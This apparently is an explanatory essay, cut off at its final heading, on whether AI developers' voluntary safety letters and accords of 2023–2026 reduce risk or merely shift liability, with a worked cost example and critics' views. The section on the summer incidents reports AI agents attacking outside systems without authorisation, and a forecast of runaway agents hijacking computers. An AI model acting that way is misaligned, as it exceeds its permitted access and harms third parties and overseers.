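# Do AI developers' voluntary safety letters reduce risk or only shift liability?

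## What the letters say and who signs them

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier developers, have published statements about the dangers of their own products, and their chief executives and employees have signed others. The best known of these companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A safety letter is any public statement on AI danger that these companies, their executives or their staff sign, whether the signers warn of harm, ask someone else to act or promise to act themselves. These letters include open letters with more than a thousand names, essays by a single chief executive, a page of text signed by the US president, and a set of principles that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

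No law required any of these letters, and people disagree about what they achieve. Supporters see them as a first step toward slowing a dangerous race between companies. Critics say that development continues much as before, and that the letters mainly settle in advance who will be blamed if something goes wrong: the government that failed to regulate, the rival that would not slow down, or the outside evaluator who approved the model.

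Reducing risk means making a harm less likely or less severe, whereas shifting liability changes only who bears the cost or the blame. Suppose a developer promises to hire an outside auditor. If the auditor finds a fault in a model and engineers repair it before release, the risk has fallen. If the auditor finds nothing and the model later does damage, the developer can point to the clean report to shift the blame without having reduced the risk. Since the same promise can lead to either result, it matters a good deal exactly what the signer promised and in whose name.

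### Four kinds of letter

The simplest kind of letter is a warning, which only states that a danger exists. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers, but it didn't commit them to any specific action.

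In a request, the signers ask another party, usually a government, to act. One example is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter in which employees of frontier developers ask the US government to support an international effort. Signing it binds no one, so the government doesn't have to reply and the signers can keep working at the same speed.

Lawyers and policy writers call a promise about the signer's own conduct a voluntary commitment, meaning that no law required the company to make it. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made one in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that the company was "unilaterally committing" to let outside evaluators work inside it (Amodei, 2026). The company does owe something under this promise, but a one-sided public promise generally creates no contract, so no other party could sue simply because the company changed its mind.

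Several companies can also make the same promise together in a joint accord, usually hosted by a government or a public body. The main example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("the Accord"). Joint promises appeal to companies because a burdensome precaution puts a developer at less of a disadvantage if its rivals take it too.

Many documents mix these kinds of statement. Amodei's essay contains a warning, a promise and several requests, sometimes within one paragraph, so readers can easily mistake the whole text for a promise.

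The capacity in which a person signs also matters. An employee's signature commits only that employee, and the website of *Pacing the Frontier* carries a notice that the signers' comments "do not necessarily represent any company's views". The line is harder to draw for a chief executive. In July 2026 Amodei signed the staff letter as one of 1,171 "employees". In September he made a commitment on his company's behalf in an essay on his personal website. At the end of that month he signed the Accord, a pact with the president, as his company's representative. The executives signed it by hand but wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

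### Liability in plain terms

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to answer for a breach of law. Exposure is a broader term for everything a developer can expect to lose if its system does harm, including damages, penalties and reputation. Three routes to liability recur in arguments about safety letters.

Negligence is taking less care than a reasonable person or company would, and so harming someone to whom that care was owed. Product liability is a maker's or seller's duty to pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, often even if it was careful. A deceptive practice is a statement or omission by a business that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions.

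A broken promise alone does not establish negligence, product liability or a deceptive practice. The first two also require that somebody suffered harm, and the third requires that the promise was likely to mislead. Lawyers do not yet know how these rules will work when an AI system acts with little human direction. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and cited uncertainty over which laws apply as one reason.

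### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the first widely read pause letter in March 2023. A pause letter is a safety letter whose signers call for AI development to stop or slow. The signers of this one asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable public model, for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Most signers had no training runs of their own to stop, and the most prominent ones worked outside the leading developers. These included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, who publicly launched his own developer, xAI, a few months later.

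In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House under President Biden. Among other things, they agreed to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, to guard the trained models against theft, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. None of them agreed to slow down. Three years later, under a different president, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed again at the White House, but Amazon and Microsoft did not.

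Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have had little to study while they waited. He argues that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world, or deceive or manipulate to any significant degree. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about the value of delay, though he still rejected a halt.

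### The staff letter of July 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* starts from the automation of AI research, meaning the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. The leading companies believe they could be close to it. Nobody can say exactly how much it would speed up progress, but the signers see a real risk that capabilities will advance faster than anyone can understand or control the results. Society may then need to buy time for security measures and stronger oversight. Yet every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the technical and institutional means to slow everyone at once. The letter's only request is therefore that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

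That is narrower than the 2023 request. The signers want the means to slow down later, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now or promise to do anything themselves. Some went further in the personal comments beside their names. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like labs to start designing mechanisms for slowing down voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally and that survival depends on coordination.

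"Staff letter" is also a slightly misleading name. Amodei signed as chief executive, and the other signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They help decide how fast their companies move. When they ask the government for a way to slow the field, they are asking for a limit on decisions that are partly their own, unlike a junior engineer who signs the same sentence.

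### The summer incidents and Amodei's two essays

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In the most serious case, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack has since led to a class action against OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) adds four cases of unauthorised access that Anthropic reported and a testing incident at Meta.

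The staff letter's statement does not mention such attacks. Amodei cites them in his September essay as one of his two reasons for writing it, along with AI having begun to speed up its own development. He concedes that the Hugging Face incident hurt no one and cost little, but he worries about a similar group of agents that disregards its instructions in the same way and has greater abilities. He estimates that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do damage that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one executive's forecast, given as a worry, but it is unusually specific for a safety letter because it includes a mechanism, a timeframe and a dollar figure.

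His remedy is pacing: slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. He proposes three steps.

Amodei's first step is to embed evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. He gives the example of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and promises, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. He cites a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though he notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding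 with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

The essay's only promise is the embedded evaluators, and it applies only to Anthropic. Amodei calls on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. The two kinds of coordination depend wholly on parties who had signed nothing. The essay therefore commits Anthropic only to more scrutiny. Amodei also argues at length for a slower pace and believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger, but the industry-wide limits he has in mind depend on others.

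*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. By then Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators. Amodei adds that the company has taken several voluntary "first steps" towards the framework, which it hopes to formalise over time. He repeats his view that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Neither essay is therefore a pause letter in the 2023 sense, but both fit the wider definition because they call for slower development.

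The November essay also describes how one company's promise might change the conduct of companies that never made it. Amodei calls this the race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a voluntary commitment could reduce risk well beyond the company that signs it. His evidence is his own experience as an employer, and he grants that commercial competition also pushes companies in the opposite direction.

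### The White House Accord

President Donald Trump and six executives signed the Accord, formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, after a meeting at the White House. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign. The text fills one page, and the signatures are on another. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence."

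The signers believe that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They say each company should set up four layers of controls and audits, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces in some detail. The September text had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some dates with government officials in December.

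| Layer | What each company should do | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
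| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes the problems found | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that someone fixes the problems found | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

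"Alignment" means how closely a model pursues the aims its makers intended. The clause about models that hack is evidently a response to the summer's incidents.

The Accord's design is much like the way large listed companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of the board. However, US law requires the audit of accounts, and a regulator can punish a false one. The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino points out, and Duball found that the White House had announced no mechanism to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. He named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive practices.

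The most obvious omissions are penalties, deadlines and an enforcer, but the four layers leave other gaps. As Webindia123 and Mascellino describe them, they don't require a company to publish its auditor's findings or hold back a model that fails. The company chooses the auditor, who judges whether its controls work as the company intended, not whether they are strict enough. None of the layers addresses the pace of development, even though the meeting followed calls from developers to slow down. Amodei has since written that the Accord "advocated similar steps" to his embedded evaluators. That is a generous reading, because an embedded evaluator has continuing access, while an auditor who visits once a year would satisfy the Accord's wording.

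News reports differ on how firm the language is. Webindia123 writes that the document "mandates" the four layers, while Mascellino writes that companies "should" establish them. The difference is less important because the closing lines are firmer than either verb suggests. In them, the signers say that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and that their companies are committed to the steps whether or not that happens.

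The people at the table disagreed about what they had signed. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the pact only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same phrase. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. His reading is hard to reconcile with the charge that letters push responsibility onto others, since the developers take it on themselves, at least in the Accord's wording. The Accord does not address whether they would also pay for a failure.

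In early October Trump set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The task force gave the Accord a body that follows up, which it had lacked. It met the companies on 3 December and agreed on the dates with them. The list of companies at that meeting includes SpaceX in place of xAI, which was on the September list. Musk runs both companies.

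LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the new deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary and notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Stan's description fits the evidence better, because the White House says each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January, according to a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Even so, the dates help anyone who wants to judge the Accord, because from January 2027 outsiders can ask each of the six companies whether it has hired an auditor, and who it is.

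### The Dumfries House Principles

The most recent joint accord came from Britain in early December 2026. About two months earlier, King Charles III had invited developers and others to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that holds conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the text. The companies that signed include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

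Under the ten principles, developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control, and will act with prudence, fairness and respect for human dignity. Protecting the environment is one of the main goals. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said at the time that AI should be a tool for science and human progress rather than an autonomous entity to which people risk ceding control.

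LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They are also so general that it would be hard to show a signer had broken them. An outsider can find out whether a company has an auditor, but two honest people could study the same model and disagree about whether its makers had been prudent.

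## The argument that letters shift responsibility

Critics who say that safety letters shift responsibility use "responsibility" to mean at least three things: legal liability, reputational blame and political responsibility. A company can escape one and still face the others, and some letters relieve signers of one kind while adding to another.

### Three kinds of responsibility

Legal liability is the narrowest of the three kinds of responsibility. A court or regulator settles it, often years after the harm, by imposing a sum of money or an order. Reputational blame is a loss of trust among customers, recruits, investors and the public, which can happen within hours and without proof. Political responsibility is the expectation that a particular body will prevent a kind of harm, and will answer to voters or legislators if it fails. This expectation exists before any harm occurs, so a letter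 can shift it on the day of publication.

Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers. A court may find that the developer took reasonable care and owes the hospital nothing. Customers may leave the developer anyway because they no longer trust it. Voters may ask why the health ministry let hospitals run on software that was so easy to attack.

Amodei's response to the attack on Hugging Face also accepted some blame while passing on some political responsibility. The class action that followed is against OpenAI, but Amodei wrote in September that it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, and that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them. He added that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents. An executive who only wanted to shift blame would be unlikely to have written that. But people expect governments,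 rather than any one company, to deal with the failures of a whole industry, so describing the attack as an industry failure shifts some of the responsibility to governments.

Governments can also gain by shifting responsibility to developers, though critics of safety letters usually describe developers shifting it to the state. Trump did this after the White House meeting in September, when he told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to an Associated Press story published by NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, at a time when data centres faced local opposition from both parties. Beckedahl (2026) reports in *KI-Weltuntergang wird durch moralisch-bindende Selbstregulierung verhindert* that Trump said no when someone asked whether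 protection from AI required more than people who love their country. If a signer's model later does serious damage, Trump can say that the companies had promised to prevent it.

### Shift and reduction

A pure shift in responsibility changes who answers for a harm but not the harm's probability or size. If a letter changes both the risk and who answers for it, one can still test for a shift by holding the risk at its new level and asking whether the signers bear a smaller share of it than before.

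A pledge could shift liability without reducing risk if it moved the job of screening users from the developer to the businesses that build products on its model. If those businesses screened no better than the developer did, just as many criminals would get through, but the victims of any damage would sue the business instead of the developer.

*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in September 2026 to strengthen the safeguards and make sure it met a cybersecurity threshold. The delay may have reduced risk without shifting responsibility. If the stronger safeguards work, fewer people can misuse the model. OpenAI remains just as answerable for any misuse that still occurs.

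If developers agreed to let a government agency test every model and block the dangerous ones, they would both reduce risk and shift some responsibility to the agency. The testers would catch some faults, but when a harmful model got past them, the public would blame the agency as well as the developer.

Elon Musk's three-word response to Amodei's September essay, "Dario is right," neither reduced risk nor shifted liability. Musk did not commit xAI to anything or say who else should act, and it is hard to imagine anyone accepting the post as an excuse after an accident. Grech (2026) remarks in *Dario Is Right* that Musk gave up nothing by posting it.

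A letter can also shift responsibility to the developer that signs it. A developer that promised to compensate everyone harmed by its models would take on a cost that others now bear. It would also have a new reason to prevent the harm, so changing who pays can reduce the risk.

### The argument in four premises

The critics' argument, laid out in full, has four premises:

1. Signing the letter costs the signers little.
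2. The signers name someone else who must act first.
3. If harm follows, less of the cost or blame falls on the signers than would have fallen on them without the letter.
4. The signers build and release models as they would have anyway.

The conclusion that letters shift responsibility without changing risk rests almost entirely on the premises about blame and conduct. The low cost explains why a company with no plans to change would sign, and naming another party explains where the blame goes. The conclusion would still hold for an expensive letter that named nobody, if the letter protected the company from blame and left its conduct unchanged.

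The argument also leaves out the possibility that a letter reduces risk by prompting people other than its signers to act. If the US government helped develop the tools that the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for, and then used them well, the danger could fall even if no signer had changed anything of their own accord. The critics therefore also need to assume that nobody else acts on the letter.

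Trump gave them some support. As Grech recounts, he rejected pacing as a gift to China. Two days after Amodei's essay, he called its premise a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. That same month, though, the White House agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small step in the direction Amodei had asked for and one he applauds in his November essay. The two governments announced it around a state visit, and such visits take a long time to prepare, so the essay Trump attacked probably had little to do with it.

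### Which letters fit the argument

The premise that letters demand little of their signers fits warnings and requests best. An employee who signs a request gives up a few minutes. Executives may draw political attacks, as Amodei's essay did from the president. Promises vary more in what they demand. A company that lets outside evaluators work in its offices gives up some control over what outsiders learn about it. The auditor and board committee that the Accord calls for cost real money, but for some of the companies at that White House meeting, an audit would cost a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars they are spending on data centres and other infrastructure.

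If signing a letter requires no sacrifice, careful and careless developers would both sign it, so the signature does not help outsiders tell them apart. A promise that requires a large sacrifice is better evidence, because a developer that did not mean to keep it would be less willing to make that sacrifice.

Requests are also the letters where signers most plainly name someone else who must act. Amodei's September essay is a mixed case, since Anthropic can bring in evaluators by itself but cannot limit its rivals' speed. He wrote that the three steps of his plan need not happen strictly in order. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on artificial general intelligence since before the field had that name, thinks the plan was never going to succeed. The title of Goertzel (2026), *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, suggests that failure was part of the calculation.

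The argument holds even if the signers are sincere. Suppose they want the government to act, and it refuses. They can continue as before and truthfully say that they asked. The refusal shifts political responsibility to the government, whether or not the signers expected the refusal.

The Accord fits this premise badly because its signers wrote that each company is responsible for the safety of its own technology. Warnings also fit it badly, since many don't specify who should act.

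| Kind of letter | Does it cost little to sign? | Do the signers name someone else who must act first? | Could it lower their cost or blame after a harm? | Could their conduct stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Yes | Usually not | Uncertain: they warned people, but they also knew | Yes, since they promise nothing |
| Request | Yes | Yes | Yes, especially if the other party refuses | Yes, at least until the other party acts |
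| Voluntary commitment | Depends on the promise | No | Yes, if an outsider approves the work | Only if they break the promise or already did what it says |
| Joint accord | Little for a large company | Not in the Accord | Yes, through an auditor or a shared standard | Yes, if the standard is loose |

The two right-hand columns describe possible effects, and testing whether they occur requires different evidence for each column. Court rulings, settlements and customers' reactions after an accident show whether a letter protected its signers. Training schedules, release dates and safety work show whether it changed their conduct, but only when compared with what the companies would otherwise have done.

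That comparison is hard to make. OpenAI delayed Astra in the week that ended with Amodei's essay, so the essay is unlikely to have caused the delay. The July staff letter might have contributed, or OpenAI might have delayed the model anyway because of the summer's attacks. Critics and supporters therefore can't judge whether letters work just by counting releases and delays.

### A worked example

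An invented case shows how one of the premises about blame and conduct can hold without the other. A model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, which is less than the damage Amodei fears from a group of runaway agents. A precaution costing $300 million would cut the chance to 0.4%. This would reduce the expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability) by 0.6% of $100 billion, or $600 million. Society would be $300 million better off after the cost of the precaution, so the developer ought to take it.

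The developer sees a smaller benefit because it can pay at most $50 billion before it runs out of money, and it expects a court to hold it liable only half the time. Its expected saving from the precaution is the fall in probability multiplied by the most it can pay and the chance that it has to pay, which is 0.006 × $50 billion × 0.5, or $150 million. The precaution costs $300 million, so a developer that cares only about money will not take it.

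A letter can raise or lower the chance of liability. A clean audit might persuade a court that the developer was careful, reducing the chance to 30%. Or the developer might have admitted the danger so clearly that liability becomes certain.

| Most the developer can pay | Chance of liability after the harm | Developer's gain from the precaution | Decision at a cost of $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
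| $50 billion | 30% | $90 million | Skip it |
| $50 billion | 50% | $150 million | Skip it |
| $50 billion | 100% | $300 million | Break even |
| $100 billion | 50% | $300 million | Break even |
| $100 billion | 100% | $600 million | Take it |

If the letter lowers the chance to 30%, it only shifts cost. Without the precaution, the expected harm is $1 billion. Before the letter, the developer could expect to pay $250 million of that, and everyone else would bear $750 million. After it, the developer's share falls to $150 million and everyone else's rises to $850 million. This moves $100 million of expected cost to other people and leaves the probability of the harm at 1%.

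Even when liability is certain, it only makes a developer indifferent between preventing a harm and paying for it. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" when it has too little money to pay what a court orders. A developer with $50 billion is judgment-proof against half of a $100 billion harm, so it has no financial reason to prevent that half. A letter may change how a court sees the developer, but it doesn't increase the amount the developer can pay.

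With other numbers, a letter could increase the expected harm. Suppose the same precaution cost only $120 million. At a 50% chance of liability, the developer would take it because it would gain $150 million from it. If a letter then cut the chance to 30%, the gain would drop to $90 million and the developer would stop taking the precaution. The expected harm would rise from $400 million to $1 billion, so critics who say that letters leave the risk unchanged would be understating the problem in this case.

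The opposite is also possible. Suppose the developer considering the $300 million precaution has promised to let embedded evaluators in. If a harm occurs, their presence lowers its chance of liability to 30%. But if it skips the precaution, the evaluators will say so publicly, and it will lose customers worth $250 million. Taking the precaution saves $90 million in expected liability and $250 million in business. That total of $340 million exceeds the $300 million cost, so the developer takes the precaution. The letter has both protected the signer and reduced the risk, so the premise about blame is true but the premise about conduct is false.

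Finally, suppose a letter makes liability certain but the precaution costs $400 million. The developer still declines to take it because it would gain only $300 million, although society would gain $600 million. The developer now bears more of the cost of an accident but behaves as before. The premise about conduct is then true even though the premise about blame is false, so evidence for one is never enough to establish the other.

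The example is simplified. Nobody knows the probability of a harm like this to within a tenth of a percentage point, and the people who run these companies have motives besides money. But it helps in comparing the critics, who disagree about which of these numbers matters most.

### Sacks and Marshall on liability

David Sacks wants developers to face the ordinary consequences of selling a dangerous product. He left his post as the White House "AI czar" in March 2026 but still chairs the president's council of science advisers. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sacks had responded that the two companies should slow down and stop asking for anything in return. He objected in particular to a waiver of antitrust law and to an approval process that would override product liability. He thinks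 liability and market pressure already discipline developers.

*AI巨头喊放慢，是在跟美国政府讨价还价*, an article from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, summarises an interview in which Sacks treats safety as a basic duty of any company. He says that developers should put safety, reliability and predictability first without getting legal exemptions in return. He also doubts that only the government can make AI safe, and thinks that companies who say so are bargaining with it. Sacks comes close to stating outright the second and third premises, that the companies name the state as the party that must act and that they want protection in exchange.

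His remedy works better for moderate harms than for enormous ones. Suppose the harm is $10 billion, which the developer in the example could pay in full, and a $30 million precaution lowers its probability by the same 0.6 percentage points. If liability were certain, the precaution would save the developer an expected $60 million, so the developer would take it. With the $100 billion harm, the developer only broke even on the precaution when liability was certain. This may not trouble Sacks, who told CBS News (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026) that the fear of AI is "becoming a panic". Someone who thinks catastrophes are very unlikely can reasonably rely on courts to deal with smaller harms. But Amodei thinks catastrophes are a real danger within a year, and courts act only after the damage.

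Josh Marshall, founder of the news site Talking Points Memo, agrees with Sacks about liability but little else. In the site's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, he finds it hard not to see the proposed slowdown as "at least a somewhat good development", though he recognizes that the executives may want to head off stricter regulation or may have overextended themselves financially. His larger concern is externalities, the costs a business imposes on people outside it. He sees the past 25 years of large technology companies as mostly a history of not paying these costs.

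In the worked example, the externality is the $750 million of expected harm that falls on everyone except the developer. Marshall's position fits that example well, because he can welcome a letter that leads a company to take more care and still object that the company is not paying for the damage it may do. His view also separates an executive's motives for a slowdown from its effect on safety, which the four-premise argument tends to confuse. An executive can have selfish reasons for a slowdown that makes everyone safer.

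Some on the left share Sacks's suspicion of the companies' requests. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but they also propose a way to structure safety talks between companies until they see better leadership in Washington.

### Karpf and Wheeler on who writes the rules

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) is more worried about who controls the safeguards. He accepts that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes, but thinks Amodei's concern comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after two profitable quarters in a row, and Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

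That is a telling remark about priorities, but it does not show that the company's conduct stayed the same. The premise concerns what Anthropic builds and when it releases it, and a share sale is only indirect evidence of that. A company can sell shares and hold back a model in the same month, although the sale may make holding back harder because new shareholders will expect growth.

Karpf's second complaint is that all of Amodei's proposals help Anthropic. The government would require every developer to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has, so its rivals would bear most of the new cost. Anthropic could also revise the proposals whenever they got in its way. This may well be true, but it does not count against the practices. A rule requiring a fire extinguisher in every kitchen favours the restaurant that already owns one, but it still prevents fires. Karpf has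 a better case when he says Anthropic would support only the regulation that suits it, since rules chosen that way would leave out the ones the company most needs.

Karpf criticizes the embedded evaluators most. Amodei compares them with supervisors inside banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose enormous fines. He then asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators with the same skills, studying the same data, earn a fifth as much, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn the same amount, the money will have to come from funders with a large stake in Anthropic's success. Either way, Karpf expects the company to capture its evaluators.

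Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved misleading accounts. The comparison strengthens his point about salaries but weakens his point about government backing, because US law already required Enron to have its accounts audited, and that requirement did not secure an independent audit while Enron was paying the auditor. Andersen's approval also did not save Enron's leaders, some of whom went to prison. Andersen's reputation was ruined along with Enron's, which suggests that an outside reviewer can be blamed too without much reducing the blame on the company.

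Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, similarly argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord leaves developers free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Beckedahl provides evidence for this claim, noting that the companies intend to set the standards for their controls and audits at regular meetings among themselves.

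Wheeler's general view is that "Power does not regulate itself", as he writes in *The empty national AI policy framework*, a piece on the Trump administration's national AI policy. He nevertheless sees a use for offers from the industry. At the G7 summit in the summer of 2026, AI executives proposed a common framework for setting standards, in which governments and companies would share some of the work of oversight. Wheeler's *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (Brookings, 2026) recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society take part in writing the standards and someone is able to enforce them. He thus treats a voluntary offer as a starting point for negotiation, whereas the four-premise argument would treat it as an evasion. An offer that a government accepts and then tightens can reduce risk even if the companies hoped that it would not.

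Campaigners had said much the same about the White House commitments of July 2023. Common Dreams quoted the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, which called them "only a first step" and asked for enforceable accountability. The group saw some promise in the commitment to tell users when content is AI-generated, which might reduce fraud and disinformation. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said that voluntary commitments were not enough for large technology companies. Three years later, Amodei and Zuckerberg described the Accord as a start, and this repetition makes it a little harder to believe that further steps will follow.

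### Can one company slow down alone?

Amodei's main reply to these critics is that the most important step is not his to take, because competition makes it hard for a developer to slow down alone, as the staff letter had warned. In his September essay, he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. If he is right, developers who ask someone else to act are accurately describing who can help.

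The worked example gives this reply some support. Suppose that $200 million of the precaution's $300 million cost is business lost to rivals who skip it and release sooner. If every rival took the precaution, that loss would disappear and the cost would fall to $100 million. At its existing chance of liability, the developer gains $150 million from the precaution, so it would now take it. An agreement among rivals to take the precaution would therefore reduce risk without changing who pays for an accident.

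Sacks answers that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier. He thinks they lead in market share, revenue growth and model ability, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for them to agree not to build it. In his view, they therefore cannot present the race as something other people are doing to them. The replies to Amodei's essay seem to support his argument. Grech reports that within hours Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised that OpenAI would bring in independent evaluators too. Musk agreed in three words, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious but supportive.

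However, none of them named a limit on speed. Sacks's answer also gets weaker as the number of capable developers grows, because if Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down together, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers could continue. Nor does Sacks speak for the whole government. He told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but Trump condemned slowing down, saying it would help China.

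"One company cannot slow down alone" may mean that the company would not survive, or that it would survive but not change the outcome. Amodei relies mostly on the second meaning. He writes that a developer who declines to build the technology either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. In November, he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He evidently thinks stopping is possible, so the argument is about whether it would do any good.

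A company that could slow down but expects no benefit from doing so is still responsible for what it builds in the meantime. Amodei's own view of risk makes this conclusion hard to avoid. He says that the size of the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build the technology and the societies that govern it, and he rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice." If so, the builders must answer for their choices even while they wait for governments to act.

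He also admits that a leading company has more power to pull others towards safer practices, but speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. He says that Anthropic has given up revenue, or a large part of its lead, at many points for the sake of its mission. Such sacrifices are the right kind of evidence against the premises about cost and conduct, because the company loses something by making them and they change what it does. They also suggest that a leader has some room to slow down by itself because, unlike the company in second place, it can lose part of its lead and still be in front.

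### A qualified defence of self-regulation

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, views the Accord more favourably than Wheeler or Karpf do. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" and sees it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. He also says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

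The usual case for self-regulation is that companies understand their own systems better than an agency can, and can change a standard faster than a legislature can change a law. Both points have merit in a field where models improve every few months. A shared standard could also increase the signers' legal exposure, because a court might one day use it to judge whether one of them had been careless.

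Londoño and Wheeler agree that the Accord is voluntary and incomplete, but disagree about whether companies will write a useful standard. The first drafts should help settle this. Londoño will have the stronger case if the standards the companies agree on ever require one of them to hold back a model it wanted to sell, and Wheeler will if every model passes.

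## How signing changes a developer's exposure under existing law

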